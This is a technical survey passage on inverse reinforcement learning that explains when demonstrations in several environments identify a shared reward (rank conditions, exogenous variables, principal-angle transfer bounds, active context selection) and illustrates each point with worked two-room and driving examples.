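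### Features from random behaviour, and how mixed dynamics interfere

Zero-shot reinforcement learning prepares an agent to act well, without further training, on rewards that it will see only later. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that train with no reward at all from methods that train on invented rewards, which carry no information about the later tasks. Both kinds can learn from random behaviour, so they can be unsupervised in the strict sense.

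The resulting features don't always keep their meaning across contexts. Di Ventura and colleagues describe Hilbert representations, which place states so that the distance between two states reflects the number of steps from one to the other. If someone moves a wall, the number of steps changes, and so does the correct placement of the states.

*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman et al., 2025) describes a related problem in forward-backward representations, which consist of two networks. The backward network B(s) gives features of a state, which the agent uses to express a reward. The forward network F(s,a,z) predicts the future totals of these features under a policy with code z. Bobrin and colleagues trained both networks on random trajectories from several floor plans with different doors. The best move from a given square depended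 on which door was open. Because the forward network didn't receive the floor plan, it averaged the possible futures and produced policies that suited none of the plans.

They fixed this with a third network, which reads a short trajectory and summarises the current dynamics for the forward network. In a task with four rooms, this raised the score on new layouts from 0.15 to 0.40. Grouping the policy codes by their dynamics raised it to 0.61. Giving the forward network a label for each training layout scored 0.90 on those layouts but only 0.10 on new ones.

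The same information did harm in the backward network, so Bobrin and colleagues kept that network the same for all contexts. This fits the shared reward assumption, under which the features that express the reward should stay fixed and the predictions of their future totals should change with the dynamics. Training one feature map on all contexts also need not cause interference, because a feature of the current state and action does not average over possible futures unless the training method builds the future into it, as Hilbert representations do.

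Adding more contexts does not always help, though. Bobrin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the agent's loss. One term in the bound reflects the networks' limited capacity, and it can only grow as the networks have more environments to fit. More environments may also bring more data, which tends to lower the bound. In their experiments, performance rose quickly up to about 25 layouts and then levelled off.

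### Separating dynamics from goals

If both the dynamics and the goals vary, a single encoder may not separate them. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) trains one encoder for dynamics and another for goals. For example, the training data might include a runner on slippery ground with one target speed and a runner on rough ground with another. The new context would then pair the slippery ground with the second speed.

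Training makes the dynamics features more similar for states with the same dynamics but different goals, and the goal features more similar for states with the same goal but different dynamics. In both cases, the states must be at the same phase of the task, such as standing, walking or running. The reward for a new state is its similarity to the average expert features for the relevant dynamics, plus its similarity to those for the relevant goal.

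Across four simulated robots, this method scored 0.93 to 0.97 of the expert's return on new pairings, while the single-encoder method from 2025 scored 0.50 to 0.57. When only the dynamics varied, both methods scored 0.96 to 0.98, so the experiments give no reason to prefer two encoders for demonstrators who share one goal.

The two-encoder method also needs much more supervision. It needs the environment to provide labels for the dynamics, goal and phase of every state, and it needs 20% of the states from one expert trajectory in the new context. On Half Cheetah, it scored 0.95 with 20% of those states, 0.53 with 10% and 0.04 with none. Its reward includes a term for the dynamics, so it is not a shared reward of the form w·φ(s,a).

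The goal features were also not fully separated from the dynamics. A small classifier could identify the dynamics from the goal features 34.5% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Gui and colleagues attribute this to a training margin that allows some similarity between unrelated states.

### When a feature is missing

Suppose the features don't quite span the reward, but the best weights w* leave an error of at most ε for every state and action:

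|r(s,a) − w*·φ(s,a)| ≤ ε.

For any policy, the total reward under the true reward and under the approximation then differs by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1−γ). Now compare the truly optimal policy with the policy that is optimal for the approximation. Moving from the true reward to the approximation can lower the first policy's value by at most ε/(1−γ). Under the approximation, the other policy does at least as well. Moving back can lower its value by another ε/(1−γ). Its regret, the true reward lost by using it, is therefore at most

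2ε/(1−γ).

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted return is at most 100, so a small error at each step can reduce the return by up to a fifth of the maximum. The argument does not depend on the dynamics, so the bound holds in every context where the error stays below ε.

This guarantee applies only to the best weights, which may not be the weights the learner fits. For example, a driver might choose between two roads at every step, losing 1 point per unit of roughness and gaining 0.1 points from a sea view. If the features include roughness but omit the view, the best weight on roughness is close to −1, and a weight of exactly −1 leaves an error of at most 0.1.

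In the region where the demonstrations take place, the coast road has a view and a roughness of 0.01, while the inland road has no view and a roughness of 0. The coast road is therefore worth 0.09 points more. A learner whose only feature is roughness must set 0.01w = 0.09 to match this difference, so it infers w = 9, which would mean that the driver strongly prefers rough roads.

This weight fits the demonstrations perfectly. But in a region without views, the learner prefers a road with a roughness of 0.5 to a smooth one and loses 0.5 points at every step. The total loss is 50, more than double the bound of 20. The formula holds if ε is replaced by the fitted weight's own error, but that error is 5 points per step on the rough road, so the bound becomes 1,000. The learner also can't calculate this error without knowing the true reward.

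Di Ventura and colleagues describe a partial remedy for agents that receive the reward directly. The agent picks the weights that minimise the average squared error between w·φ(s,a) and the reward over its data. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner sees behaviour instead of rewards, so it can't calculate this fit. Even with rewards, the average error can be low while the errors in rare states are large.

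Learning more features from the same data won't help if the sensors don't record what matters, such as the hardness of a fruit. A person can point out that hardness matters and ask for a touch sensor. People can also teach a feature directly by answering questions about it, as in the stove example from Forsey-Smerek and colleagues. Those answers are also labels, but for features rather than rewards.

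Teaching features this way takes effort for each one, but the designer knows what each feature is supposed to mean. An autoencoder's outputs don't come with known meanings, so Gui and Doshi interpreted theirs by changing one state variable at a time and measuring how much the compressed state changed. For Ant, the compressed state responded most to the body's forward speed, which is a sensible thing for a running robot's reward to depend on.

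## When several contexts pin down one reward

Once the features are fixed, the demonstrations have to supply the weights, and at the junction one season of driving isn't enough. A soft-optimal driver's log-odds of braking late (the logarithm of the probability of braking late divided by the probability of braking early) equal the difference in value between the two actions, divided by λ. Compared with braking early, braking late changes the expected features by (−2, 0.01) in summer and by (−2, 0.5) in winter. With λ = 1, the driver's log-odds are 1.8 in summer and −8 in winter, so the learner gets one equation from each season:

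−2w₁ + 0.01w₂ = 1.8 (summer)

−2w₁ + 0.5w₂ = −8 (winter)

Either equation alone has infinitely many solutions. Subtracting the summer equation from the winter one leaves 0.49w₂ = −9.8, so w₂ = −20 and w₁ = −1, which are the driver's true weights.

This works because braking late has different consequences in the two seasons. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) explains that, in general, how far one environment can determine a reward depends on the span of the feature differences between the trajectories possible there. In its two-environment example, a reward learned in the richer environment works in both, but one learned only in the poorer environment can fail in the richer one.

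The junction is an easy case because the trip ends quickly. In a longer task, the value of an action includes the value of everything that happens afterwards, which the learner doesn't observe. Each new context therefore adds evidence about the reward, but also a new set of unknown values.

### In one context, any value function fits

For a soft-optimal demonstrator whose future choices are also soft, λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

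r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. With enough demonstrations, the learner can estimate the policy π and the dynamics P. The values V never appear in the data. Cao and colleagues proved that any function v can take their place. If the learner picks a v and computes r from this formula, a demonstrator with that reward would follow exactly the observed policy, and its values would be v.

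The proof is short. The formula makes r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) equal to λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The softened maximum of this over actions is

λ log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the soft values. That equation has only one solution, as Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows by proving that each round of the calculation shrinks the distance between any two candidate solutions.

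Using v instead of the true V is equivalent to potential shaping with the potential V − v, which leaves one free number for each of the n states.

The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward λ log π(a|s). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a trivial estimator. It fits the behaviour of any soft-optimal demonstrator perfectly, but it only restates the policy as a reward.

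*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, even with infinitely many states or actions, the demonstrator's behaviour under fixed dynamics determines the reward only up to shaping and changes to the reward in situations the demonstrator never encounters.

### A second context with the same reward

Suppose the demonstrator also acts in a second context, with dynamics P₂, policy π₂ and unknown values v₂. The reward is the same, so the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

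λ log π₁ + v₁ − γP₁v₁ = λ log π₂ + v₂ − γP₂v₂.

P₁v₁ is the expected value of v₁ in the next state. With k actions, there are nk equations and 2n unknowns, so two actions give as many equations as unknowns.

The equations can determine the reward only up to an additive constant, because adding b/(1−γ) to every entry of v₁ and v₂ adds b to every reward. If they allow no other change to v₁ and v₂, they determine v₁ up to a constant, and the formula then gives the reward up to a constant.

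Cao and colleagues call two contexts "value-distinguishing" if v₁ − γP₁v₁ can equal v₂ − γP₂v₂ everywhere only when at least one of the two functions is constant. They proved that two such contexts identify the reward up to a constant, but the definition is awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action a, let P₁ᵃ and P₂ᵃ be the n × n tables of transition probabilities in the two contexts, and let I be the identity matrix. Place the blocks

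[ I − γP₁ᵃ   I − γP₂ᵃ ]

for all the actions on top of one another. The two contexts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. (The rank is the number of independent columns. The matrix has 2n columns, and the constant always makes one of them redundant.)

If the rank is lower, some other change to the reward leaves both policies the same, so more demonstrations in these two contexts cannot help. If the two contexts are identical, the rank is n and all n free numbers remain. A third context may remove the ambiguity that two leave, and the required rank is then 3n − 1.

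The pseudocode from Rolland and colleagues needs two corrections before it is used to implement the test. It reverses the signs of the value terms in the reward formula. It also inverts a matrix that has no inverse when the rank is exactly 2n − 1, which can be fixed by using a pseudo-inverse or setting one of the values to zero.

### Two rooms

In a small example that shows how the equations work, a demonstrator is in one of two rooms and at each step can stay or try to switch to the other, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. Each step in room 2 gives R more reward than a step in room 1, and switching carries no penalty. An attempt to switch succeeds with probability p, which is 1 in context A and 0.5 in context B. If it fails, the demonstrator stays in the same room.

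Let D be the value of room 2 minus the value of room 1. Trying to switch out of room 1 raises the chance of being in room 2 at the next step by p, so the log-odds of switching out of room 1 are γpD. In room 2 they are −γpD. Subtracting the soft value of room 1 from that of room 2 gives

D = R + γD − γpD, so D = R/(1 − γ + γp).

The last term, −γpD, appears because the option to switch is worth more in the worse room. In A, D = R and the log-odds of switching out of room 1 are R/2. In B, D = 4R/3 and the log-odds are R/3. With R = 1.2, the log-odds are 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, so the demonstrator tries to leave room 1 about 65% of the time in A and 60% in B.

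Now suppose a learner sees only context A and allows each of the four combinations of room and action to have its own reward. Writing D_A for the unknown difference in value, the formula for the reward gives:

- staying in room 2 pays 0.6 + 0.5D_A more than staying in room 1;
- switching out of room 1 pays 0.6 − 0.5D_A more than staying there;
- switching out of room 2 pays 0.6 − 0.5D_A less than staying there.

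Every value of D_A fits the behaviour in A. Context B gives the same list with 0.4 + 0.5D_B in the first line and 0.4 − 0.25D_B in the other two. If the reward is the same in both contexts, then

0.6 + 0.5D_A = 0.4 + 0.5D_B

0.6 − 0.5D_A = 0.4 − 0.25D_B.

The only solution is D_A = 1.2 and D_B = 1.6. Room 2 therefore gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 more reward than room 1, and switching does not reduce the reward.

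The matrix from Rolland and colleagues predicts this without using the policies at all:

| | v_A, room 1 | v_A, room 2 | v_B, room 1 | v_B, room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, room 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay, room 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switch, room 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Switch, room 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The two "stay" rows have the same sum as the two "switch" rows, so one row is redundant. The rank is 3, which is 2n − 1 for n = 2. If switching succeeded equally often in both contexts, the rank would fall to 2.

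If the only feature is "in room 2", context A is enough to determine the reward. The feature doesn't depend on the action, so switching must carry no penalty and 0.6 − 0.5D_A must be zero. This gives D_A = 1.2 and a weight of 1.2.

### Fixing the reward by assumption instead

Economists face the same problem in models of dynamic discrete choice, where they infer preferences from sequences of decisions about jobs, purchases or investments. They usually solve it by choosing an anchor action in each state and assuming they know its reward. These rewards supply the n missing numbers, so one context is enough.

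Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", and the two-room example shows why. Suppose an analyst sees only context A and assumes that staying has zero reward in either room. Then D_A = −1.2, and the analyst concludes that the reward for switching is 1.2 in room 1 and −1.2 in room 2. The table compares this reward with the true one and the trivial estimator.

| Reward | Staying in room 2 minus staying in room 1 | Switching out of room 1 minus staying there | Log-odds in A | Log-odds in B |
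|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Trivial estimator, log π_A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Staying assumed to pay nothing | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

All three rewards fit A perfectly. The trivial estimator predicts no change in B, because it rewards the attempt to switch whether or not the switch succeeds. The anchored reward predicts that the demonstrator will try to leave room 1 more often when switching becomes unreliable, but the real demonstrator tries less often. A second context avoids the need to guess if the demonstrator wants the same thing in both.

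### Checks in simulated tasks

Rolland and colleagues tested the rank condition on randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions. For all 100 random seeds, the rank was 35, which is the required 2 × 18 − 1. Cao and colleagues had recovered rewards in problems of this size without checking whether their own condition held.

Rolland and colleagues also used a grid of 100 squares in which a move goes to a random neighbouring square with probability α and otherwise goes as intended. They set α to 0.4 in one context and 0.2 in the other. The reward depended on both the square and the direction, with penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down, 10 for moving left and none for moving up. The rank condition held, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant.

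The grid is the more informative test because real contexts often differ in only one respect, such as friction or the position of a wall. Two random transition tables differ almost everywhere, so full rank is unsurprising there. In the grid, a change in noise alone was enough, which is encouraging. But the method received the exact transition tables and the demonstrators' exact policies, so these experiments test the algebra, not whether the method can learn from a limited number of demonstrations.

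Instead of changing the dynamics, Rolland and colleagues kept the noise fixed and gave the two demonstrators different discounts, and the reward was again determined up to a constant. This requires the actions to have sufficiently varied effects. Specifically, if the designer subtracts each action's transition table from that of one reference action and stacks the differences, the resulting matrix must have rank n − 1.

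### Fewer possible rewards need fewer contexts

The shared linear reward assumption makes identification easier because it rules out most of the rewards that shaping would produce. Suppose there are d features, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Let Fᵃ be the n × d table of their values for action a. Rolland and colleagues stack two rows of blocks for every action:

[ I − γP₁ᵃ   I − γP₂ᵃ   0 ]

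[ I − γP₁ᵃ   0   Fᵃ ]

The upper row requires the contexts to agree on the reward, as before. The lower row adds the requirement that any change to the reward must be a weighted sum of the features. The rank the matrix needs depends on whether some weighted sum of the features equals 1 for every state and action:

- If one does, the learner can't detect a constant added to the reward. The two contexts identify the reward up to that constant if and only if the rank is 2n + d − 1.
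- If none does, a constant is not among the possible rewards. A rank of 2n + d then identifies the reward exactly, including its level.

In the two rooms, the feature "in room 2" can't produce a constant, and the matrix has full rank, 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. But one-hot indicators for every state add up to 1, so they can determine the reward only up to a constant.

This matrix still has more than 2n columns, so it is impractical for a task with millions of states. Villin and colleagues instead work directly with the d weights in w and measure how sensitive the demonstrator's policy is to changes in them. If a change in some direction has no effect on the policy in a given context, demonstrations in that context cannot reveal the weights in that direction, however many there are. The directions that have an effect form the context's identifiable subspace. The sum of these subspaces across all contexts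 gives everything the demonstrations can reveal about w.

These subspaces don't depend on the true weights, so Villin and colleagues can compute them before anyone gives a demonstration, using a simulated agent that acts at random. Their method also accounts for states the demonstrator cannot reach, whereas the earlier theorems assumed the data would cover every state.

Rewards that depend only on the state are a useful special case. For such a reward, subtracting the formula for one action from the formula for another removes the reward and leaves

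λ [log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] = γ Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a₀)] v(s′).

Only the n values remain unknown, so one context can determine them up to a constant if the actions' effects vary enough. The test is the same as the one for demonstrators with different discounts. In the two rooms, this equation is 0.6 = 0.5D_A.

Cao and colleagues show how this can fail when the outcome of every action is certain. For example, on a board where every move takes the agent to a square of the opposite color, black or white, adding 1 to the reward on black squares and subtracting 1/γ on white ones changes no decision, because the two changes cancel over each pair of steps. They also point out that most observed policies don't fit any reward that depends on the state alone. A designer who assumes such a reward therefore needs to justify that assumption, just as an economist needs to justify an anchor action.

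### Exogenous variables defeat any number of contexts

Suppose the driver at the junction enjoys sunshine, and the state includes the weather. The driver cannot affect the weather, so this preference does not change when they brake. We therefore cannot tell from the demonstrations whether sunshine is worth 5 points, 50 points or nothing.

Rolland and colleagues proved that this happens with every exogenous variable, which they define as any part of the state whose next value depends only on its own current value. The variable may influence everything else and may follow different patterns in different contexts.

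The reason is that any reward for the weather is a form of shaping. Let g(e) be an arbitrary reward for each kind of weather e, and let h_c(e) be the expected discounted total of g from now on in context c. Then

g(e) = h_c(e) − γ E[h_c(e′)|e],

which has exactly the form of the terms that the learner can add to the reward in one context without changing the policy. The same g has this form in every context. If c is a rainy region, h_c differs from its counterpart in a dry region, but the difference is g in both cases. With q kinds of weather, at least q free numbers remain, however many contexts the learner observes.

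Rolland and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid where wind pushes the agent one extra step in a random direction, with different direction probabilities in each context. The ambiguity shrank as they added demonstrators, up to the fourth, and then stopped shrinking. They conjecture that the number of demonstrators at which this happens is linked to the number of wind directions.

Their financial example is closer to real data. A firm decides how much to invest, given its capital and a productivity level it doesn't control. Capital and productivity each have 20 possible levels, so there are 400 states. The two contexts differ in how strongly productivity fluctuates. The matrix had rank 552, but pinning down the reward required rank 799.

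With 800 columns, a rank of 552 leaves 248 free numbers, and the 20 productivity levels account for only 20 of them. Much of the rest probably arises because the two contexts are too similar. Capital responds to investment in exactly the same way in both, so moving reward between levels of capital has the same effect in each, and comparing the contexts can't reveal it.

Three features removed the ambiguity: the firm's output, its capital after depreciation and its investment, with true weights of 1, 1 and −1. The rank rose to 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, so the two contexts identified all three weights exactly. This works because no weighted sum of these features depends only on productivity or matches the other hidden changes to the reward. The result holds only if these are the right features, which can't be checked from the rank.

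No set of contexts can determine the weight on a feature that depends only on an exogenous variable. For example, demonstrations in many contexts can determine a weight on "driving fast in the rain", but not on "it is raining". The missing weight does no harm in planning as long as the agent can't influence the variable. It would matter if the learned reward were used in a context where the agent could, such as by choosing to drive to a sunnier region.

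### If the demonstrator is not soft-optimal

The theorems don't require a demonstrator who enjoys acting at random. In the economists' version, the demonstrator always takes the best action, given small private influences that the analyst can't see. If these influences are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choices have exactly the soft-optimal form. Kang proves that data on states and actions cannot distinguish the two explanations. Rolland and colleagues extend their results to demonstrators who maximise reward plus a different bonus for varied behaviour, if the bonus has a suitable curved shape.

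A perfect optimiser reveals much less, because the learner sees only which action is best, not by how much. Suppose switching rooms carries a penalty of x, and the demonstrator always leaves room 1 and stays in room 2. In context A, this shows only that x is at most R. In context B, where half the attempts fail, it shows that x is at most R/2. The second context narrows the range but doesn't determine x. Cao and colleagues note that earlier work by Amin and Singh recovered rewards from perfect optimisers, up to a constant and a scale factor. That work covered only rewards that depend on the state, and it needed several well-chosen environments.

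Real people fit neither model exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines what happens in a single context when the learner's model of the demonstrator is wrong. A learner that assumes soft-optimality is guaranteed to rank policies correctly only if its one mistake is in the temperature, which just rescales the reward. A learner that assumes perfect optimality loses this guarantee if its model is wrong in any way.

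With several contexts, a wrong temperature is this harmless only if it is wrong by the same factor in each. Suppose the demonstrator has a temperature of 1 in room A and 1.5 in room B, perhaps because B is less familiar. The log-odds in B then fall from 0.4 to 0.27. A learner that uses the single feature and assumes λ = 1 in both rooms would infer a weight of 1.2 from A and 0.8 from B, although the demonstrator wants the same thing in both.

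### If the learner has to estimate the policies and dynamics

The theorems also assume that the policies are known exactly, and policies are hardest to estimate where an action is rare. In winter, the driver at the junction brakes late on about one trip in 3,000. A hundred winter trips will probably include no late braking, and from that we could infer that the driver dislikes skids but not that the penalty is 20.

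Small errors in the data change the inferred reward more when the contexts are alike. If the learner estimates the log-odds in B as 0.39 instead of 0.4, with the matching error in room 2, the inferred advantage of room 2 rises from 1.2 to 1.23. If switching in B succeeded with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same error of 0.01 would raise it to 1.39. Cao and colleagues recommend measuring this sensitivity by the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest, since the smallest is always zero because of the constant. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. A large ratio means small errors in the data can cause large errors in the reward.

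Errors in the estimated dynamics can also make the rank misleading. Suppose switching succeeds half the time in both contexts, but the learner estimates the probabilities as 0.50 and 0.51. The computed rank is 3, which suggests that the contexts identify the reward, but the true rank is 2.

Rolland and colleagues therefore replace the rank with a safety margin. If the error in every transition table is at most ε (measured by the largest amount by which the error can stretch a vector of length 1), the true matrix has the required rank whenever the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds

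ε √(2k) γ.

In the two rooms, √(2k) γ = 1 and the second smallest singular value is 0.13. An error of δ in a success probability produces an ε of 2δ, so the test is conclusive if the learner knows both probabilities to within about 0.06. If switching in B succeeded with probability 0.9, the learner would need to know them to within about 0.01. The test is stricter than necessary, because with probabilities of 1 and 0.5 the true rank would fall only if the errors added up to 0.5. Rolland and colleagues also show that ε shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

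Passing this test shows that the contexts differ enough, but the inferred reward can still be wrong if the learner assumes the wrong dynamics. A learner that uses the single feature and assumes that switching always works in B would infer a weight of 0.8 instead of 1.2 from the log-odds of 0.4. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that, when the reward may depend on the next state, a learner with the wrong dynamics is not guaranteed to infer a reward with even the same best policies as the true one.

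## Choosing contexts, and predicting whether the reward carries over to a new one

Designers usually learn a reward so they can plan in a new context, which doesn't require fully identifying it. For example, the driver's unknown liking for sunshine doesn't matter where the car can't affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues' general condition for transfer is that demonstrations in the new context would not narrow down the reward any further.

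### Transfer without identification

In any one context, the learner can add certain terms to the reward without changing the demonstrator's behaviour. After observing two contexts, it can still add any term that has no effect on behaviour in either. If none of these terms affects behaviour in a third context, all the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to the same soft-optimal policy there, and the learner can use any of them. Otherwise, some reward fits every demonstration but gives the wrong policy in the third context.

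The designer can check this by counting the free numbers that remain, which is the number of columns in the identification matrix minus its rank. The reward transfers to the third context if and only if this count is the same for the two observed contexts as for all three together. Like the identification test, the calculation needs only the dynamics.

Rolland and colleagues tried this in their windy grid, which has 400 states (100 squares times four wind directions). No number of demonstrators can identify the reward there, because the wind is an exogenous variable. But after four demonstrators, each with a different distribution of winds, the condition also held for other wind distributions. The learned reward differed from the true one but still produced the right policy in a new context. Four were probably enough because any distribution over four wind directions is a weighted sum of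 four suitably different ones (some weights may be negative), so a fifth adds no information.

Their investment model gave a similar result. Observing two firms, with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04, left 248 free numbers in the reward, but the reward still transferred to a firm with shocks of size 0.6. Larger shocks don't change how capital responds to investment, so the ambiguity about the reward for capital didn't prevent transfer.

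### Contexts that barely differ

The rank condition is either met or not, and meeting it can be of no use in practice. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows this with two states, a good room worth 1 point per step and an empty room worth nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. In the first context, the demonstrator lands in the empty room 75% of the time, whatever it does. In the second, it lands there 25% of the time, except that one action in the empty room very slightly raises that chance.

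That slight difference satisfies the rank condition. But actions hardly matter in either context, so the demonstrator acts almost at random, and a reward that penalises the good room explains the demonstrations almost as well as the true one.

In the new context, an agent in the good room can stay or leave, and an agent in the empty room always returns to the good one. An agent that maximises the true reward stays in the good room and earns an average of 9.5 points across the two starting rooms. An agent that maximises the reversed reward leaves whenever it can and earns an average of 5.

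Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use principal angles to measure how much two contexts differ. In each context, the reward changes that don't affect behaviour form a subspace, and principal angles describe how far one context's subspace tilts away from the other's. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour, so all the subspaces share that direction and the first angle is always zero. The second angle is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

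In the two-room example from the previous section, where switching always works in context A, the second angle depends on how often switching works in context B. The angle is 8.1° if switching works half the time and 1.2° if it works 90% of the time. If switching never works in B, the angle is 26.6°, the largest possible.

The angle enters a bound on regret. Suppose that, under the learned reward, each demonstrator's soft value is within ε of the best possible. Then in every context with the same states and actions, the regret is at most

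Cε / sin²(θ₂/2),

where θ₂ is the second principal angle and C depends on other properties of the task. With C held fixed, the bound is 44 times larger when switching in B works 90% of the time than when it works half the time. If it never works, the bound falls to about a tenth of the half-the-time value.

The bound is more useful for comparing contexts than for predicting regret. For the usual soft-optimal demonstrator, C includes a factor equal to the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1−γ). With four actions and a discount of 0.9, this factor alone is about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the bound covers the worst case, and that restricting the reward to fewer dimensions might make learning easier.

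They also prove a bound for a learner that has seen only one context. The bound depends on the largest principal angle between that context and the new one, which should be small and is whenever the two transition tables are close. Ideally, then, a designer would observe contexts that differ from one another, but a designer with only one context can still rely on the reward in similar ones.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran their experiment in a grid where wind could push the agent one extra step. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. They varied the chance of a push from 1% to 100%, with higher chances giving a larger second angle, and collected between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. They then tested the learned reward under a south wind, and in a grid without wind where the actions had swapped directions. A higher chance of a push during the demonstrations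 made the learned reward more accurate and reduced the regret in both tests, as the theory predicts.

### Designing contexts from scratch

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how quickly a learner could find the reward if it could choose the dynamics freely. They assumed that the demonstrator always takes an optimal action, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the learner sees what the demonstrator would do in every state.

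The learner first looks for the best state. It pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator either stay in its current state or move back and forth between it and its partner. A demonstrator who stays shows that its current state is at least as good as the partner. One context can compare every pair at once, so each round halves the number of candidates. The learner finds the worst state in the same way.

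The learner then offers a gamble in each remaining state. The demonstrator can either stay there permanently or gamble, which leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the demonstrator gambles, the learner raises α in the next context, and otherwise lowers it. The value of α that makes the two options equally good gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The learner can run this search for all states in parallel.

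The number of contexts needed grows only with the logarithm of n/ε, where n is the number of states and ε is the allowed error. With 1,024 states and an error of 0.001, about 30 contexts are enough. But in most real environments, a designer cannot send a driver or a mouse from any state to any other with a chosen probability.

Amin and Singh also consider a learner that must choose from a limited set of contexts. Their greedy rule picks the context that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of possible rewards, whatever the demonstrator does. They prove that it needs only a logarithmic factor more contexts than the best possible strategy to rule out nearly as much.

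In one test, the demonstrator moved through mazes on a 10 by 10 grid with one square worth 10 points, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Amin and Singh tried 100 random mazes one at a time, with several settings of a standard method. Even the best combination of maze and setting misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points.

### Choosing the context with the most to reveal

Villin and colleagues describe a more recent approach, from *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by Kleine Büning, Villin and Dimitrakakis, which picks the context where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. It produced more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than choosing contexts at random, but it has no guarantee on the number of demonstrations needed. It is also slow, because the number of planning problems in each round grows with the number of contexts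 and the number of rounds so far.

Villin and colleagues provide a guarantee and a cheaper rule. Their learner has a fixed set of contexts and a budget of demonstrations. In each round it picks a context, watches one or more trajectories there, and updates its weights by minimising

L(w) = Σᵢ [ V*ᵢ(Πᵢw) − (Πᵢw)·φ̂ᵢ ].

Here φ̂ᵢ is the demonstrator's average feature total in round i, and V*ᵢ is the best soft value attainable in that round's context. The projection Πᵢ removes the parts of w that the context can't reveal. Without it, chance variation in the feature totals could push the estimate in directions the demonstrations give no evidence about. If we ignore the projection, the gradient of the loss is the gap between the feature totals of the best policy for w and those of the demonstrator. The learner therefore looks for a single w that closes this gap in all the contexts it has seen.

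The curvature of the loss measures how much a context can reveal. For context c, it is the matrix of second derivatives of the best soft value:

H_c(w) = ∇²V*_c(w).

The learner needs fewer demonstrations to estimate the weights in directions where the loss curves more steeply. The loss is flat outside the context's identifiable subspace.

The junction involves only one choice, so its curvature has a simple form. If q is the probability of braking late, and δ is the resulting change in expected features compared with braking early, then

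H_c = q(1−q) δδᵀ / λ.

A context is informative when the driver's choice is close, which makes q(1−q) large, and depends on a weight the learner doesn't yet know. Suppose the learner has already watched many summer trips. These leave the weights uncertain in one direction, (0.005, 1), which is almost entirely the skid weight. The curvature in this direction is about 0.00008 in winter, because the driver almost never brakes late. If braking late at a slushy junction causes a skid 10% of the time, both actions lose the driver 2 points, so q is 0.5 and the curvature is about 0.002. One trip through slush is therefore as informative as about 25 trips on ice, although ice differs more from summer.

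The selection rule makes this comparison for every direction v. Let H be the sum of the curvature matrices from all the rounds so far. For each context, the learner calculates

g(c) = max over v of (vᵀH_c v) / (vᵀH v),

and picks the context with the highest score. (The directions v include only those that at least one available context can reveal.) The score compares what one more round in c would add with what the learner already has. Villin and colleagues prove that the regret in c is at most g(c) times a factor that is the same for every context, so the rule goes wherever the guarantee is weakest. Their main experiments use a variant that takes all directions into account, not only the one with the highest ratio.

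The curvature depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so it uses its current estimate instead. Early estimates may be poor, so the learner first cycles through the contexts and then switches to the rule. The ideal time to switch also depends on the true weights, so Villin and colleagues could not calculate it and used a third of the budget for cycling.

### How the error shrinks

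After N trajectories in total, the regret in any available context is at most of the order of

d* d_U / N,

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent directions in w that the available contexts reveal between them, and d* is a similar number adjusted for chance variation in the feature totals. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The result requires that cycling use up at most half the budget and that no round include too many trajectories.

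The number of contexts affects only how long the first phase lasts. The bound for a learner that always cycles through the contexts has the number of contexts in place of d_U. Active choice therefore has a better bound only when there are more contexts than directions to learn, for example when many contexts are redundant.

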